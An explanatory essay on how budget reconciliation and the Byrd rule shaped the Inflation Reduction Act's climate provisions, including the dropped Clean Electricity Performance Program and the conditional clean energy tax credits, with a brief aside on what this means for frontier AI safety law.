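# Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule: how they shaped climate policy in the Inflation Reduction Act, and what they imply for frontier AI law

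## How reconciliation and the Byrd rule work

Budget reconciliation is a procedure that lets the US Senate pass tax and spending changes by simple majority, with limited debate. Congress created it in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 and first used it in 1980. By July 2025 it had produced 24 laws, according to *Budget Reconciliation Measures Enacted into Law Since 1980* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. One of them, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, was arguably the most significant step Congress had ever taken on climate change.

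A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but section 313 of the Budget Act, the Byrd rule, lets any senator challenge provisions that are unrelated to the budget. A climate law passed this way therefore had to work through tax credits, grants and fees. It could not contain free-standing mandates, which are legal duties to do or not do something, whether or not federal money is attached. Safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them) would face the same restriction in a budget bill.

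### From budget resolution to final vote

Opponents can filibuster most Senate bills. The Senate sets no general limit on debate, so they can block a final vote until 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate, a step called cloture. A party with 51 seats can therefore have a majority for its bill and still fail to pass it. Reconciliation avoids this problem because the Budget Act limits debate on reconciliation bills, so they can reach a final vote without cloture.

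In the first of the procedure's two phases, the House and Senate adopt the same budget resolution, a plan for federal spending and revenue that does not go to the president for signature. The resolution contains instructions to particular committees. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Reconciliation Process* (2025), each instruction requires a committee to change spending, revenue or the debt limit, and sets a dollar target, a period and a reporting date. The instruction cannot dictate the policy. The resolution for 2016, for instance, required the Senate Finance Committee to reduce the deficit by $1 billion over ten years but let it decide how.

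A committee without a reconciliation instruction contributes nothing to the bill, and provisions in its jurisdiction do not belong there. One budget resolution can support at most three reconciliation bills, one each for spending, revenue and the debt limit, and Congress has usually combined them into one. A majority using the procedure therefore tends to put everything it can into a single bill.

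In the second phase, the committees write their parts, and the Budget Committee of each chamber combines them without substantive changes. If the bill raises or cuts taxes, the Constitution requires it to start in the House. Once it reaches the Senate floor, opponents cannot filibuster the bill or even the motion to take it up. The two sides split 20 hours of debate equally. Senators may offer any number of relevant amendments, and they can keep offering them after the 20 hours end because the law limits debate but not voting. This leads to the "vote-arama," a run of back-to-back votes, often overnight, with perhaps two minutes of explanation for each amendment. The bill then needs only a simple majority on the final vote, and the vice president can break a tie.

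### The six tests

In the early 1980s, before the Byrd rule existed, Senate committees began using reconciliation bills, which were guaranteed a final vote, to carry measures unrelated to their instructions. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 such items in the 1985 bill. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to adopt his amendment restricting them, and Congress made the rule permanent in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022). Byrd wanted to keep irrelevant fights from wrecking budget bills and to stop majorities from avoiding ordinary Senate debate on matters that deserved it.

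The rule's word for offending matter is "extraneous." A provision is extraneous if it fails any one of six tests, for which the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) gives most of the following cases:

- It changes neither revenue nor outlays (the money the Treasury actually pays out), and it is not a term or condition of either. An amendment expressing the Senate's opinion on Medicaid expansion fell on this ground in 2017.
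- It costs money, and the committee responsible has missed its target. In 1996 the Finance Committee's part of a welfare bill came up about $881 million short of the required savings for fiscal year 2002, which allowed Senator Trent Lott to strike Medicaid spending from it.
- It lies outside the committee's jurisdiction. A 2015 amendment on guns failed because that subject belongs to the Judiciary Committee, and only the finance and health committees had instructions.
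- Its budget effect is merely incidental to its policy effect. A 2017 provision to let families use tax-favored savings accounts for homeschooling failed this test.
- It adds to the deficit after the budget window (the years the bill covers, usually ten), and nothing else in that committee's part of the bill makes up the loss. A 2003 amendment would have ended certain revenue increases in 2015, two years after that bill's window closed.
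- It changes Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs. In 2015 even language about the use of Social Security numbers was too much.

Four of these tests are fairly mechanical, and can usually be settled with a cost estimate, a list of committee jurisdictions or a look at the Social Security Act. The budget-window test is the reason so many large tax laws contain expiry dates. In 2017 Republicans could make their cut in the corporate tax rate permanent because they paired it with other changes that offset its cost in later years. They lacked enough offsets for the cuts in individual rates, so they made those temporary.

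The two remaining questions are what counts as a term or condition and what counts as merely incidental. Both require judgment, and most of the serious argument is about them.

### Terms and conditions

A provision that does not itself change spending or revenue may stay in the bill if it sets the "terms and conditions" of spending or revenue elsewhere in the bill. The statute does not define that phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service, the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, has in the past described terms and conditions as matter necessary or essential to determining how the government distributes outlays or collects revenue.

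A rough check is therefore whether deleting the clause would change the cost estimate for the rest of the provision. Suppose a tax credit goes only to households below a certain income. Removing the income limit would raise the cost because more people would claim the credit, so the limit is a term of the credit. If the same section opens with findings about the hardships of those households, deleting the findings would not change the cost, so they are extraneous. Eligibility criteria and benefit formulas typically pass, while policy statements, short titles and rules for interpreting the law have failed.

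In *Reconciliation Debate, Byrd Rule, 2016 Budget Process* (2015), Tori Gorman, then the Senate Budget Committee's parliamentarian, adds reports, studies, and language that overturns court decisions to the examples of extraneous matter. The inclusion of reports matters for any regulatory subject because a duty to report something to the government is often the mildest first step in regulating it. Such a duty has no budget effect on its own, so to stay in a reconciliation bill it would need to be a real condition of a payment or a tax.

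In *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 2022* (2023), Dotson and Maghamfar, who worked on the 2022 law as committee counsel, report that drafters could include words only if the words themselves had a budget effect or were a necessary term of something that did. They say this sharply limited the definitions and program details that drafters could write into the law.

A provision can pass the first test even if the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills cost, cannot say how much the provision would change spending or revenue. Under a 1993 precedent, the CBO only has to affirm that there would be a change. There is also a formal exception for certain provisions without a budget effect, but the chairmen and senior minority members of two committees must certify the provision, which makes the exception close to useless for a party-line bill.

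### Merely incidental

The merely incidental test compares a provision's budget effect with its policy effect, and CBO estimates only the budget effect. A provision can fail even if its budget effect is undisputed and runs to many billions of dollars, because its policy effect may be larger still. A provision with a small budget effect can pass if it contains hardly any policy. The Congressional Research Service warns that there is no bright line, because every comparison is specific to its case.

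A dispute from 2015 shows how much drafting can matter. The House had passed a reconciliation bill repealing the individual mandate, the part of the Affordable Care Act that required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the repeal was extraneous. Repealing it along with a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion net over ten years. She weighed those savings against the 270 million people the individual mandate covered and concluded that the policy effect far outweighed the budgetary one. Her office had already agreed in 2009 that a reconciliation bill could not create the mandate, and she reasoned that such a bill therefore could not repeal it either.

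Senate Republicans then rewrote the text to leave the mandate in the law but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. Some argued that this was the same policy, and it is hard to see much practical difference, but MacDonough allowed it. She wrote that penalties are inherently budgetary and that reconciliation exists to "adjust the levers on the budgetary aspects of broad policy structures." President Obama vetoed that bill, but Republicans cut the individual penalty to zero in the same way in their 2017 tax law.

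One can fairly call this formalism, but drafters can use it. A change to a rate, a formula or a penalty has a much better chance of surviving than a change to the underlying command. Gorman includes "provisions that modify behavior" among her examples of extraneous matter. Read literally, that can't be right, since nearly every tax credit exists to modify behavior. The sensible reading is that a provision may change what people do by changing what they pay or receive, but it gets into trouble when the change in behavior is primary and the money is incidental.

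### How senators enforce the rule

The Byrd rule is not enforced automatically, and most of the enforcement happens in private before the bill reaches the floor, in a process Senate staff call the "Byrd bath." Staff bring the text to the parliamentarian, argue about which provisions comply, and receive her advice. The sponsors can then redraft or drop a doubtful provision. According to Gorman, the outcome of these arguments depends on the statute, precedent, the wording and the cost estimate, but also on how persuasive the senators and their staff are and on the parliamentarian's own judgment.

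If a disputed provision stays in the bill, a senator has to object on the floor by raising a point of order. The presiding officer rules on it with the parliamentarian's advice. Before the ruling, any senator may move to waive the rule, which takes 60 votes. After the ruling, a senator may appeal, and overturning the ruling also takes 60 votes. A waiver lets the provision stay even though it breaks the rule, whereas a successful appeal changes what the rule means in future cases.

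When the chair sustains a point of order, only the offending text comes out and the rest of the bill carries on. The cut can be very small: in 2017 Democrats removed the single phrase "tuition-paying" from a tax on university endowments. (A few violations are more dangerous. A House bill that touches Social Security's core programs, or that contains matter outside the jurisdiction of every instructed Senate committee, can lose its protected status altogether and fall back under the filibuster.)

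The parliamentarian only advises, but presiding officers normally follow her advice. The Republican majority leader publicly backed MacDonough, who has held the post since 2012, even when President Trump demanded her dismissal, Roll Call reported in *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026).

Senators who object under the Byrd rule usually win. The Congressional Research Service counted 83 points of order under the rule through August 2022, and the chair sustained 73 of them at least in part. Senators moved to waive the rule 69 times and lost 60 of those votes. In 23 of the 60 defeats, at least 51 senators voted for the waiver, so the rule blocked a provision that a majority of the Senate wanted.

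Of the 73 successful points of order, 48 blocked floor amendments and only 25 removed text already in a bill or conference report, so the total is a poor guide to how often a majority's own drafting fails. The total also omits provisions that sponsors withdraw on private advice during the Byrd bath, because those withdrawals produce no vote and no formal precedent. The count includes no estimate of the rule's deterrent effect, but the rule removes more than the floor record shows.

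### Two rulings from 2021

Democrats pushed the limits of the merely incidental test twice in 2021 and lost both times. They first tried to include a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour in that year's pandemic relief bill. CBO had estimated that a nearly identical stand-alone bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years. It also estimated that the bill would directly affect 17 million workers, affect the pay of another 10 million who earned slightly more, and eliminate 1.4 million jobs by the end of the phase-in. Despite the budget effect, MacDonough advised in February that the wage increase was extraneous. Employers would pay nearly all of the higher wages, and the effect on the Treasury was a by-product.

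Senator Bernie Sanders offered the increase as an amendment anyway. On March 5 the motion to waive the rule failed by 42 votes to 58, and the amendment fell. The Senate was divided 50-50, so at least eight members of the Democratic caucus voted no. It seems the $15 wage would have struggled to win a simple majority even without the Byrd rule, though a vote on a waiver is not quite a vote on the policy.

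In the second case, in September 2021, Democrats tried to use the bill that later became the Inflation Reduction Act to open a path to permanent residence for several large groups of immigrants, including people brought to the country as children. They argued that the provision would change federal spending because new permanent residents would qualify for federal benefits. MacDonough accepted that there was a budget effect but advised that the policy change far outweighed it. Becoming a lawful resident changes where a person may live and work for the rest of their life, and benefit payments are a small part of that.

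Both proposals regulated or changed something outside the budget, and their budget effects followed from that. Neither failed because its estimated budget effect was too small, so a larger cost estimate would probably not have saved either one.

### The Inflation Reduction Act's route through the Senate

Democrats knew these limits but chose reconciliation because they had no other way to pass a climate bill of this size. They held 50 Senate seats, with Vice President Kamala Harris to break ties. To overcome a filibuster, they would have needed ten Republican votes. Dotson and Maghamfar note that Republicans in both chambers consistently opposed using reconciliation for President Biden's climate agenda and that none voted for the resulting bill.

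Reconciliation let Democrats pass the bill without Republican votes, but only if every Democratic senator supported it. Sobczyk reported in *Democrats rally the troops, prepare for climate 'Byrd baths'* (2022) that at the end of July 2022 two Democratic senators had Covid and a third had been away for weeks with a broken hip, and that the party needed all three back. Because the party needed every vote, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, the caucus's least certain votes, could each block the bill.

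The Byrd rule therefore doesn't explain everything missing from the law. Days before the vote, Democrats dropped a plan to tax investment managers' "carried interest" more heavily, which they expected to raise $13–14 billion, and replaced it with a tax on stock buybacks. The Byrd rule was unlikely to have been the obstacle, since a tax increase directly affects federal revenue. Sinema had opposed that kind of change in the past, and Democrats needed her vote.

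The Senate passed the budget resolution on August 11, 2021, and the House adopted it on August 24. The House passed its much larger version of the bill, the Build Back Better Act, by 220 votes to 213 on November 19, according to the House Budget Committee's *Activities and Summary Report of the Committee on the Budget* (2022). The bill then stalled in the Senate, where Manchin would not support it. He and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced an agreement on a smaller bill in the last week of July 2022. The Senate passed that bill on August 7 by 51 votes to 50, with Harris casting the deciding vote. The House agreed to the Senate's text on August 12, and Biden signed it on August 16.

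The Inflation Reduction Act took 357 days from the adoption of the budget resolution to signature. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 23 reconciliation laws enacted by early 2025 took an average of 152 days, and the longest took 385. The 20-hour limit shortens the floor debate but not the negotiations needed to secure a fiftieth vote.

### What fell in August 2022

Outside climate policy, the most important provisions lost to the Byrd rule concerned private health insurance. The bill penalized drug companies that raised prices faster than inflation, and Democrats wanted the penalties to cover sales to privately insured patients as well as to Medicare, the federal program for older people. *What to Know Before the Senate Votes on the Inflation Reduction Act* (Rowland, 2022) listed the private-insurance part among the provisions reportedly at risk on August 5. MacDonough advised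 against it, and it was dropped. The Medicare part stayed, which makes sense under the rule because the federal government pays for much of Medicare patients' care.

A cap on what privately insured patients pay for insulin was also removed, but in public. Democrats left it in the bill, so Republicans had to object to it. On August 6 the motion to waive the rule won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed, and the chair struck the cap as merely incidental. The cap had majority support and failed because of the rule. The rule also blocked an amendment by Senator Jon Tester on the procedure for lifting a public-health restriction on entry to the country. The amendment had 56 votes but no budget effect.

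Senator Lindsey Graham also raised a single point of order against four smaller items, and nobody moved to keep them in the bill. One was the title, "Inflation Reduction Act", which had no effect on outlays or revenue. Those words do not appear in the enacted law, which is officially an act "to provide for reconciliation pursuant to title II of S. Con ..." Democrats did the same in 2025, when Schumer had the title of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act removed, as Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* records. Graham's objection also removed a policy statement about tax increases and a provision on the tax treatment of certain payments to farmers. The fourth item was $45 million for the Environmental Protection Agency to apply existing parts of the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases.

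## The clean electricity program that turned a mandate into payments

The Clean Electricity Performance Program was at the center of the Democrats' 2021 climate plan, but it was dropped from the bill about ten months before the Senate voted. President Biden wanted the country to get 80% of its electricity from carbon-free sources by 2030 and all of it by 2035. The obvious tool was a clean electricity standard, which would require electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from clean sources. A requirement alone had little chance under the Byrd rule, so Democrats designed the program as a system of federal grants and charges instead.

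### Why a plain standard would fail

Under a clean electricity standard, the regulator requires a fixed share of the power each supplier sells, say 50%, to be clean. *Clean Electricity Grants and Penalties* (Fell and Glynn, 2021) explains that a supplier can comply by generating clean power, buying it, or buying credits from someone else. Generators earn a credit for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of clean power, and suppliers that beat the target can sell their spare credits or save them for later. *A Roadmap to 100% Clean Electricity by 2035* (Stokes, Ricketts and Quinn, 2021) reports that more than 30 states and territories had similar policies by August 2021.

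Under a clean electricity standard, money moves between generators, suppliers and customers, and hardly any passes through the Treasury. In a Congressional Research Service report, *The Clean Electricity Performance Program (CEPP)*, Lawson (2021) expected a standard to have a negligible effect on the federal budget. The duty itself would therefore fail the first of the Byrd rule's six tests.

Adding fines would not help much. The CLEAN Future Act, an ordinary bill from 2021, combined a standard with compliance payments and civil penalties. The proceeds would have paid for emissions cuts, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's summary. But such fines exist to enforce the duty, and they raise nothing if every supplier complies. According to Sierra Club's *A Wonky Policy Proposal in the Reconciliation Bill*, the original idea ran into trouble because the fines were incidental.

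The parliamentarian's past advice is consistent with this. Gould (2024), in *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine*, studied rulings published by the Senate Budget Committee and interviewed senior Senate staff. He found that the parliamentarian's office strongly disfavors mandates on private parties and gives little weight to indirect budget effects, even large ones. It accepts taxes and programs that companies can choose to join much more readily.

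### How the program worked

The designers started from these constraints. In February 2021 two progressive groups, Evergreen Action and Data for Progress, published several ways to fit a clean electricity standard into reconciliation. Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota championed the version based on payments. In August New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) reported that the proposal's name had changed because of the budget requirement. E&E News reported that Smith was by then calling it "a budget line item."

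The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the text 30 to 27 on September 14, 2021. CBO had not yet estimated its cost, but the committee's Democrats put it at about $150 billion. According to Lawson, the program would have run from 2023 to 2030 and covered every electric utility in the country. Power would have counted as clean if the generator emitted no more than 0.1 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh, which included nuclear power and most renewables but excluded ordinary coal and gas plants.

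Each supplier's first-year target was four percentage points above its average clean share in 2019 and 2020, and each later target was four points above the previous year's result. The national clean share had grown by only about one point a year over the previous decade, reaching 38% in 2020.

A supplier that met its target received a federal grant, for which CATF's *Clean Electricity Performance Program* (2021), a primer from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, gives this formula:

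grant = $150 × (gain in clean share − 1.5%) × retail sales in MWh

A supplier that missed the target received no grant and paid the government $40 for every MWh by which it fell short of the full four points.

For a supplier that sells 10 million MWh a year, each percentage point is 100,000 MWh. If the supplier gains four points, it earns the grant on 2.5 of them, or 250,000 MWh, and receives $37.5 million. If it gains one point, it is three points short, or 300,000 MWh, and owes $12 million.

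| Gain in clean share | MWh that count | Rate per MWh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 400,000 short | $40 | pays $16 million |
| 1 point | 300,000 short | $40 | pays $12 million |
| 3 points | 100,000 short | $40 | pays $4 million |
| 4 points | 250,000 rewarded | $150 | receives $37.5 million |
| 5 points | 350,000 rewarded | $150 | receives $52.5 million |

(In the first year only gains above 2.5 points earned money, so a four-point gain would have brought $22.5 million.)

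The program created a strong incentive because the payoff jumped so much between a three-point gain and a four-point gain. For this supplier, raising its gain from one point to four was worth $49.5 million, or $165 for each additional MWh of clean power. The $40 charge alone would have been a much weaker incentive.

Suppliers had to use the grants to benefit their customers, for example through lower bills or new clean power, and could not pass the charge on to them. They could put off a grant or a charge for up to two years, which protected a utility whose wind farm opened late or whose dams ran low in a drought. Once a supplier reached 85% clean power, it owed nothing for missing the four-point increase as long as its share did not fall.

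### What the payments copied and what they lost

Stokes and colleagues wrote openly that the program would "mimic the impact" of a standard, and its design came close to one. It set a numerical target for each utility every year and required annual reports that the Department of Energy could audit. Fell and Glynn expected suppliers to trade clean energy credits to meet their targets, much as they would under a standard.

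The main drawback of replacing the mandate with payments was a less certain result. Lawson points out that a utility could pay the charge if adding clean power cost more, or if it could not find sites for new plants. A standard with compliance payments also lets utilities pay instead of adding clean power, so the difference is one of degree.

The moving targets were a bigger departure from a mandate. Suppose a utility at 50% had a target of 54% and reached only 52%. Its next target would be 56%, rather than the 58% it would have faced after hitting the first. A fixed standard would still require the utility to make up the missing two points, but under this program, unless it had deferred the year, it would pay once and continue from 52%.

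Even full compliance would not have guaranteed Biden's goal of 80% clean electricity by 2030. Gains of four points a year for eight years would have raised the clean share from about 38% to roughly 70%. To reach 80%, many suppliers would have had to exceed the minimum, which the grants did reward. The payments would also have ended in 2030, five years before the target date for 100% clean power.

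Fell and Glynn also found some awkward incentives. If credits cost more than $40 and a supplier could not get enough to reach four points, its best choice was to buy none and pay the charge. In a shortage, some suppliers would hold plenty of credits and others none. A supplier could also raise its clean share by helping customers use less electricity, but because the grant formula counted MWh, a supplier that met its target this way could end up with a negative grant. That flaw was easy to fix. The harder problem was that nobody could predict credit prices with much confidence, so nobody could say how much clean power the program would produce.

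### Was it still a regulation?

*Republican Views* (2021), from the Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the program "effectively an accelerated clean electricity standard" for some 3,700 utilities and said that Democrats had structured it as payments and penalties to satisfy the Byrd rule. *Reconciliation and the Clean Electricity Performance Program*, from the right-leaning think tank American Action Forum, likewise argued that the program was a veiled regulation and should fail in the Senate.

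Bloomberg's *Republicans to Fight Clean Power Program With 'Byrd' Budget Rule* reported in September 2021 that Senate Republicans planned to make this argument to the parliamentarian, who had advised against the immigration provisions days earlier. Marc Goldwein of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a nonpartisan think tank, told Bloomberg that opponents had a good case, and that the program would not comply with the Byrd rule if the parliamentarian saw it as basically a regulation.

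The drafters replied that the money was now the policy. *Don't Call it a Standard*, a paper from the center-left think tank Third Way, described the program as a budget-based alternative to a standard. Utilities would act because the government paid them to, and the cost would move from electricity bills to the federal budget. This answer has merit because the budget effect was direct and would have grown as more suppliers complied. Full compliance would have been expensive for the Treasury, since every supplier would have collected a grant.

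Gould's account of how the parliamentarian tends to rule still suggests a close case. It helped that the program involved direct spending and that its charge resembled a tax. But the program was new, and the parliamentarian's office is more receptive to changes in existing programs. The $150 billion would not have settled the matter, since the immigration plan had failed with an estimated deficit effect of $140 billion. The test officially concerns effects, but several Senate staff told Gould that the sponsors' intent matters in practice, and the program's designers had announced theirs from the start.

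At least the grants could probably have survived in some form, since paying companies to do something is ordinary budget policy. The surrounding rules were more vulnerable to challenge. Bloomberg noted that Republicans could attack the administrative provisions separately even if the grants and penalties survived. Supporters would have had to defend the ban on passing the charge to customers, for instance, as a genuine term of the charge.

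The parliamentarian appears never to have ruled on any of this. Lawson wrote on October 7 that the Congressional Research Service knew of no ruling, and within ten days the program had lost a vote it needed to pass.

### The fiftieth vote

Senator Manchin held one of the 50 votes Democrats needed and chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which had the budget instruction for this part of the bill.

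He objected that the program would waste money. "Now they're wanting to pay companies to do what they're already doing," he told CNN in September, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. He also objected that utilities would take the money without being accountable for supplying reliable power. He said at a committee hearing that if they changed their mix of power plants by 2030, "reliability could be the loser," according to The Hill's *Overnight Energy & Environment*.

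He was partly right about waste. Lawson found that state targets of 100% clean power and company goals of at least 80% together covered 69% of US electricity sales, and she warned of "windfall" payments to utilities that already planned to add clean power fast enough to qualify. But few of those plans would have reached their targets by 2030. The formula also paid nothing for the first 1.5 percentage points of clean power growth each year, a threshold above the recent national average for annual growth.

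On October 16, Axios' *Key clean power provision likely won't survive in Dems' spending bill* (2021) relayed a New York Times report that Manchin had told the administration he completely opposed the program. Democratic aides looked for a redesign, and one told CNN, "He is not there on the CEPP period" (*Pushback from Sen. Manchin likely to cut climate policy*). Smith then suggested grants to states that deployed more clean energy, according to *A key senator presented an alternative power plant program* (2021) in The Climate 202 newsletter. By early November, the House bill contained no clean electricity program.

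The Byrd rule gave the program its form and Manchin's opposition ended it, but the two are partly connected. Federal spending made the policy plausible in a budget bill, and Manchin attacked that spending. His spokesperson's statement that October objected to "using taxpayer dollars to pay private companies." A standard without payments would not have raised that complaint, but he probably would not have supported one either. Akin Gump's *House Democrats Forge Ahead with $550 Billion for Climate* (2021), a law firm's summary of the bill, says he generally opposed proposals he saw as punishing fossil fuels.

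Modelling from 2021 gives only a rough idea of what the country gave up. Burtraw, Domeshek and colleagues (2021) modelled a standard that reached 80% clean power by 2030 and found modest costs and large benefits, including better health from cleaner air. They added that if Congress passed it through reconciliation, electricity rates would probably fall because the federal government would take on much of the cost. Evergreen Action's *What Is a Clean Electricity Performance Program* publicized a much bolder analysis, which projected more than 600 gigawatts of new clean power and nearly 8 million jobs over a decade. Evergreen was campaigning for the program, so these figures deserve some caution, especially the one for jobs. The tax credits in the same bill would have produced part of these gains anyway, so the program itself would have added less than the totals suggest.

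### The carbon tax option

A carbon tax would have suited the Byrd rule better than any version of a clean electricity standard, because it raises revenue directly and needs no federal target for each utility. Its aim of changing behavior would not have been a serious problem. Gould notes that the parliamentarian's office does not try to separate taxes meant to raise money from taxes meant to discourage something, and that taxes on gasoline and tobacco do both.

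A carbon price also had practical advantages, and Fell and Glynn recommended a modest one alongside the grants. It would have encouraged utilities to switch from coal to gas in the meantime, whereas the program treated both fuels as equally unclean. It would also have steered new wind and solar farms toward the regions with the dirtiest power.

But a carbon tax lacked the votes. Carbon taxes had fallen out of political fashion, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *Carbon taxes are out, and clean electricity standards are in* indicates, and Manchin resisted measures like a tax on fossil fuels. The House bill of early November had no carbon price, according to Akin Gump's summary. It still had the clean energy tax credits, and E&E News' *Here's what Manchin told the Biden team on climate* reports that utilities had told Manchin they supported them.

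## Tax credits as the main climate instrument

The clean energy tax credits stayed in the legislation after the Clean Electricity Performance Program was dropped, and they became the largest part of the Inflation Reduction Act's climate policy. A tax credit reduces the tax that a person or company owes. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) Wage and Apprenticeship Requirements* (2025) counts 21 tax provisions subsidizing cleaner energy that the law created or changed.

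Tax credits pass the Byrd rule easily because every claim changes federal revenue directly. If a wind farm's owner earns a $20 million credit, the Treasury collects $20 million less. That revenue change is how the credit works, whereas a $15 minimum wage affects the federal budget only as a side effect. It also helped that the credits built on existing law, since Congress first enacted a production tax credit for renewable power in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Production Tax Credit* (2026).

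### How the credits work

Two credits cover electricity from plants that start operating in 2025 or later. The U.S. Code's *Clean electricity production credit*, section 45Y of the tax code, gives the owner an annual credit for ten years of either 0.3 or 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) sold. Those rates are in 1992 dollars, and the IRS adjusts them for inflation. Section 48E gives a single credit of 6% or 30% of the cost of the plant. An owner cannot claim both.

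Older credits went to named technologies, such as wind, solar and biomass. The new ones go to any plant whose greenhouse gas emissions rate is "not greater than zero." The Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026) points out that regulators were left with the complicated work of applying this short test. The IRS decided that solar, wind, nuclear, hydropower, geothermal and marine power always qualify, and owners of other plants can ask the Department of Energy for an assessment. A future zero-emission technology would qualify without a new act of Congress.

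Under the 2022 law, the two electricity credits had no fixed end date. They would start to phase out after 2032 or after the year when emissions from US power generation fell to 25% of their 2022 level, whichever came later. If emissions had stayed high, the credits could have continued long past the budget window, and their cost would have needed an offset. The Finance Committee's part of the bill also contained a minimum tax on large corporations, which would raise $313 billion according to Akin Gump's *Comprehensive Section-by-Section of the Inflation Reduction Act*. Lasting revenue of this kind probably made it possible to leave the credits without a fixed end date.

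Section 45X gives companies a manufacturing credit for each component they make in the United States and sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (H.R. 5376)* lists the rates, which include $35 per kWh of capacity for battery cells, $10 per kWh for battery modules and 7 cents per watt for solar modules. A company that makes both the cells and the modules for a 75 kWh car battery would earn $2,625 on the cells and $750 on the modules, or $3,375 in total.

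Section 30D gave the buyer of a new electric car a tax credit of up to $7,500. The credit existed before 2022, but a manufacturer's cars stopped qualifying after the company had sold about 200,000 of them. The Inflation Reduction Act removed that limit and added conditions on the buyer, the price and the battery.

An ordinary tax credit is useless to a city or a tribal government, because it owes no federal income tax. The 2022 law solved this with direct payment, which lets these governments treat most of the clean energy credits as tax they have already paid and get a refund from the Treasury. A city that builds a solar farm and earns a $5 million credit receives $5 million in cash. Most companies can use direct payment only for a few credits, such as 45X, and only for five years. They can also sell a credit to another taxpayer, who can't resell it. Direct payment turns some of the lost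 revenue into federal outlays, and a provision can pass the first Byrd test by changing either revenue or outlays.

### Conditions in place of duties

Democrats could not use a budget bill to order energy companies to pay a certain wage, but they could make the size of a credit depend on the wage. For most large clean power projects, the credit is five times higher if the developer meets two conditions:

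- Laborers and mechanics who build or repair the plant must earn at least the prevailing wage, the average for similar work in the same area.
- Registered apprentices must supply a share of the labor hours, which is 15% for projects begun after 2023. A developer who asks a registered program for apprentices and gets no reply within five business days counts as complying.

Plants smaller than one megawatt (MW) get the full rate without meeting the conditions, as do plants whose construction began before January 29, 2023. The Congressional Research Service describes the conditions as requirements for getting a larger credit, not for receiving one at all. They apply to 12 of the 21 provisions, but not to the manufacturing credit or the electric car credit.

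A 200 MW wind farm that runs at 40% of its capacity on average produces 700.8 million kWh a year. The IRS's *Publication of Inflation Adjustment Factor and Applicable Amounts* (2026) gives the section 45Y rates for 2026.

| | Rate per kWh | Credit for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | 0.6 cents | $4,204,800 |
| Conditions met | 3.1 cents | $21,724,800 |
| Conditions met, plus 10% domestic content bonus | 3.41 cents | $23,897,280 |

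(The full rate is slightly more than five times the base rate because the IRS rounds the two separately. In 2025 the rates were 0.6 and 3 cents, according to EY (2025), the accounting firm, and the ratio was exactly five.)

Meeting the wage and apprenticeship conditions is worth about $17.5 million a year to this wind farm, or $175 million over ten years at 2026 rates. The developer can legally ignore them and take the $4.2 million, but that would make sense only if compliance cost more than the extra credit, which seems unlikely for a project of this size.

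The parliamentarian's advice is usually private, so any account of why this arrangement survived is an inference. The arrangement does pass the rough check for a term or condition, because deleting the conditions would have changed what the credits cost. They would have cost more if every developer had received the full rate, and less if every developer had received the base rate. A wage condition that determines four-fifths of a payment is plainly part of the payment, although opponents could have argued that its real purpose was labor policy. The $15 minimum wage, by contrast, would have applied to employers who received nothing from the government.

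Congress also used tax credits to promote American manufacturing. A plant earns the 10% domestic content bonus if its steel and iron are American and American products make up a set share of the cost of its manufactured parts. Under section 45Y, that share was 40% for construction begun before 2025 and rises to 55% for construction begun after 2026.

The same requirement was much harsher for bodies that rely on direct payment. A city that began building a plant in 2024 without meeting it could collect only 90% of the credit. The figure was 85% for construction begun in 2025 and is zero for construction begun later. Plants under one megawatt are exempt, and the Treasury must make exceptions if American materials are unavailable or would raise the cost of construction by more than 25%. For a larger project that qualifies for no exception, the requirement is close to a mandate, because a public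 body that doesn't comply loses the whole subsidy, though it can still build the plant with its own money.

The electric car credit used conditions to serve trade policy. The 2022 law split the $7,500 credit in half. A car earned one half only if a minimum percentage of the critical minerals in its battery, such as lithium and nickel, came from the United States or a country with which it has a free trade agreement, or from recycling in North America. The other half depended on where the manufacturer made the battery's components. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, accounted for the mineral rule by looking at where carmakers could buy these minerals (*JCT Outlines Factors for IRA Clean Energy Revenue Estimates*, 2023). The condition therefore directly affected the cost estimate, as a genuine term of a tax credit should.

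But the restrictions on the credit for individual car buyers were easy to get around, because the law also gave businesses a credit for clean vehicles, section 45W, without them. The Treasury decided that a company could claim this credit for a car and then lease it to a private driver, in which case the driver's income, the car's price and the origin of its battery minerals did not matter. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* reported in February 2024 that dealers and buyers had responded by leasing more electric cars than the estimators had expected. A condition on a payment affects only people who need that payment, and many buyers could get similar money through a lease.

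### A cost without a ceiling

When Congress funds a grant program, it normally appropriates a fixed sum, and the agency has to stop making grants when the money runs out. Dotson and Maghamfar point out that the tax credits had no such limit. Anyone who met the conditions could claim them, so the cost depended on how many people did.

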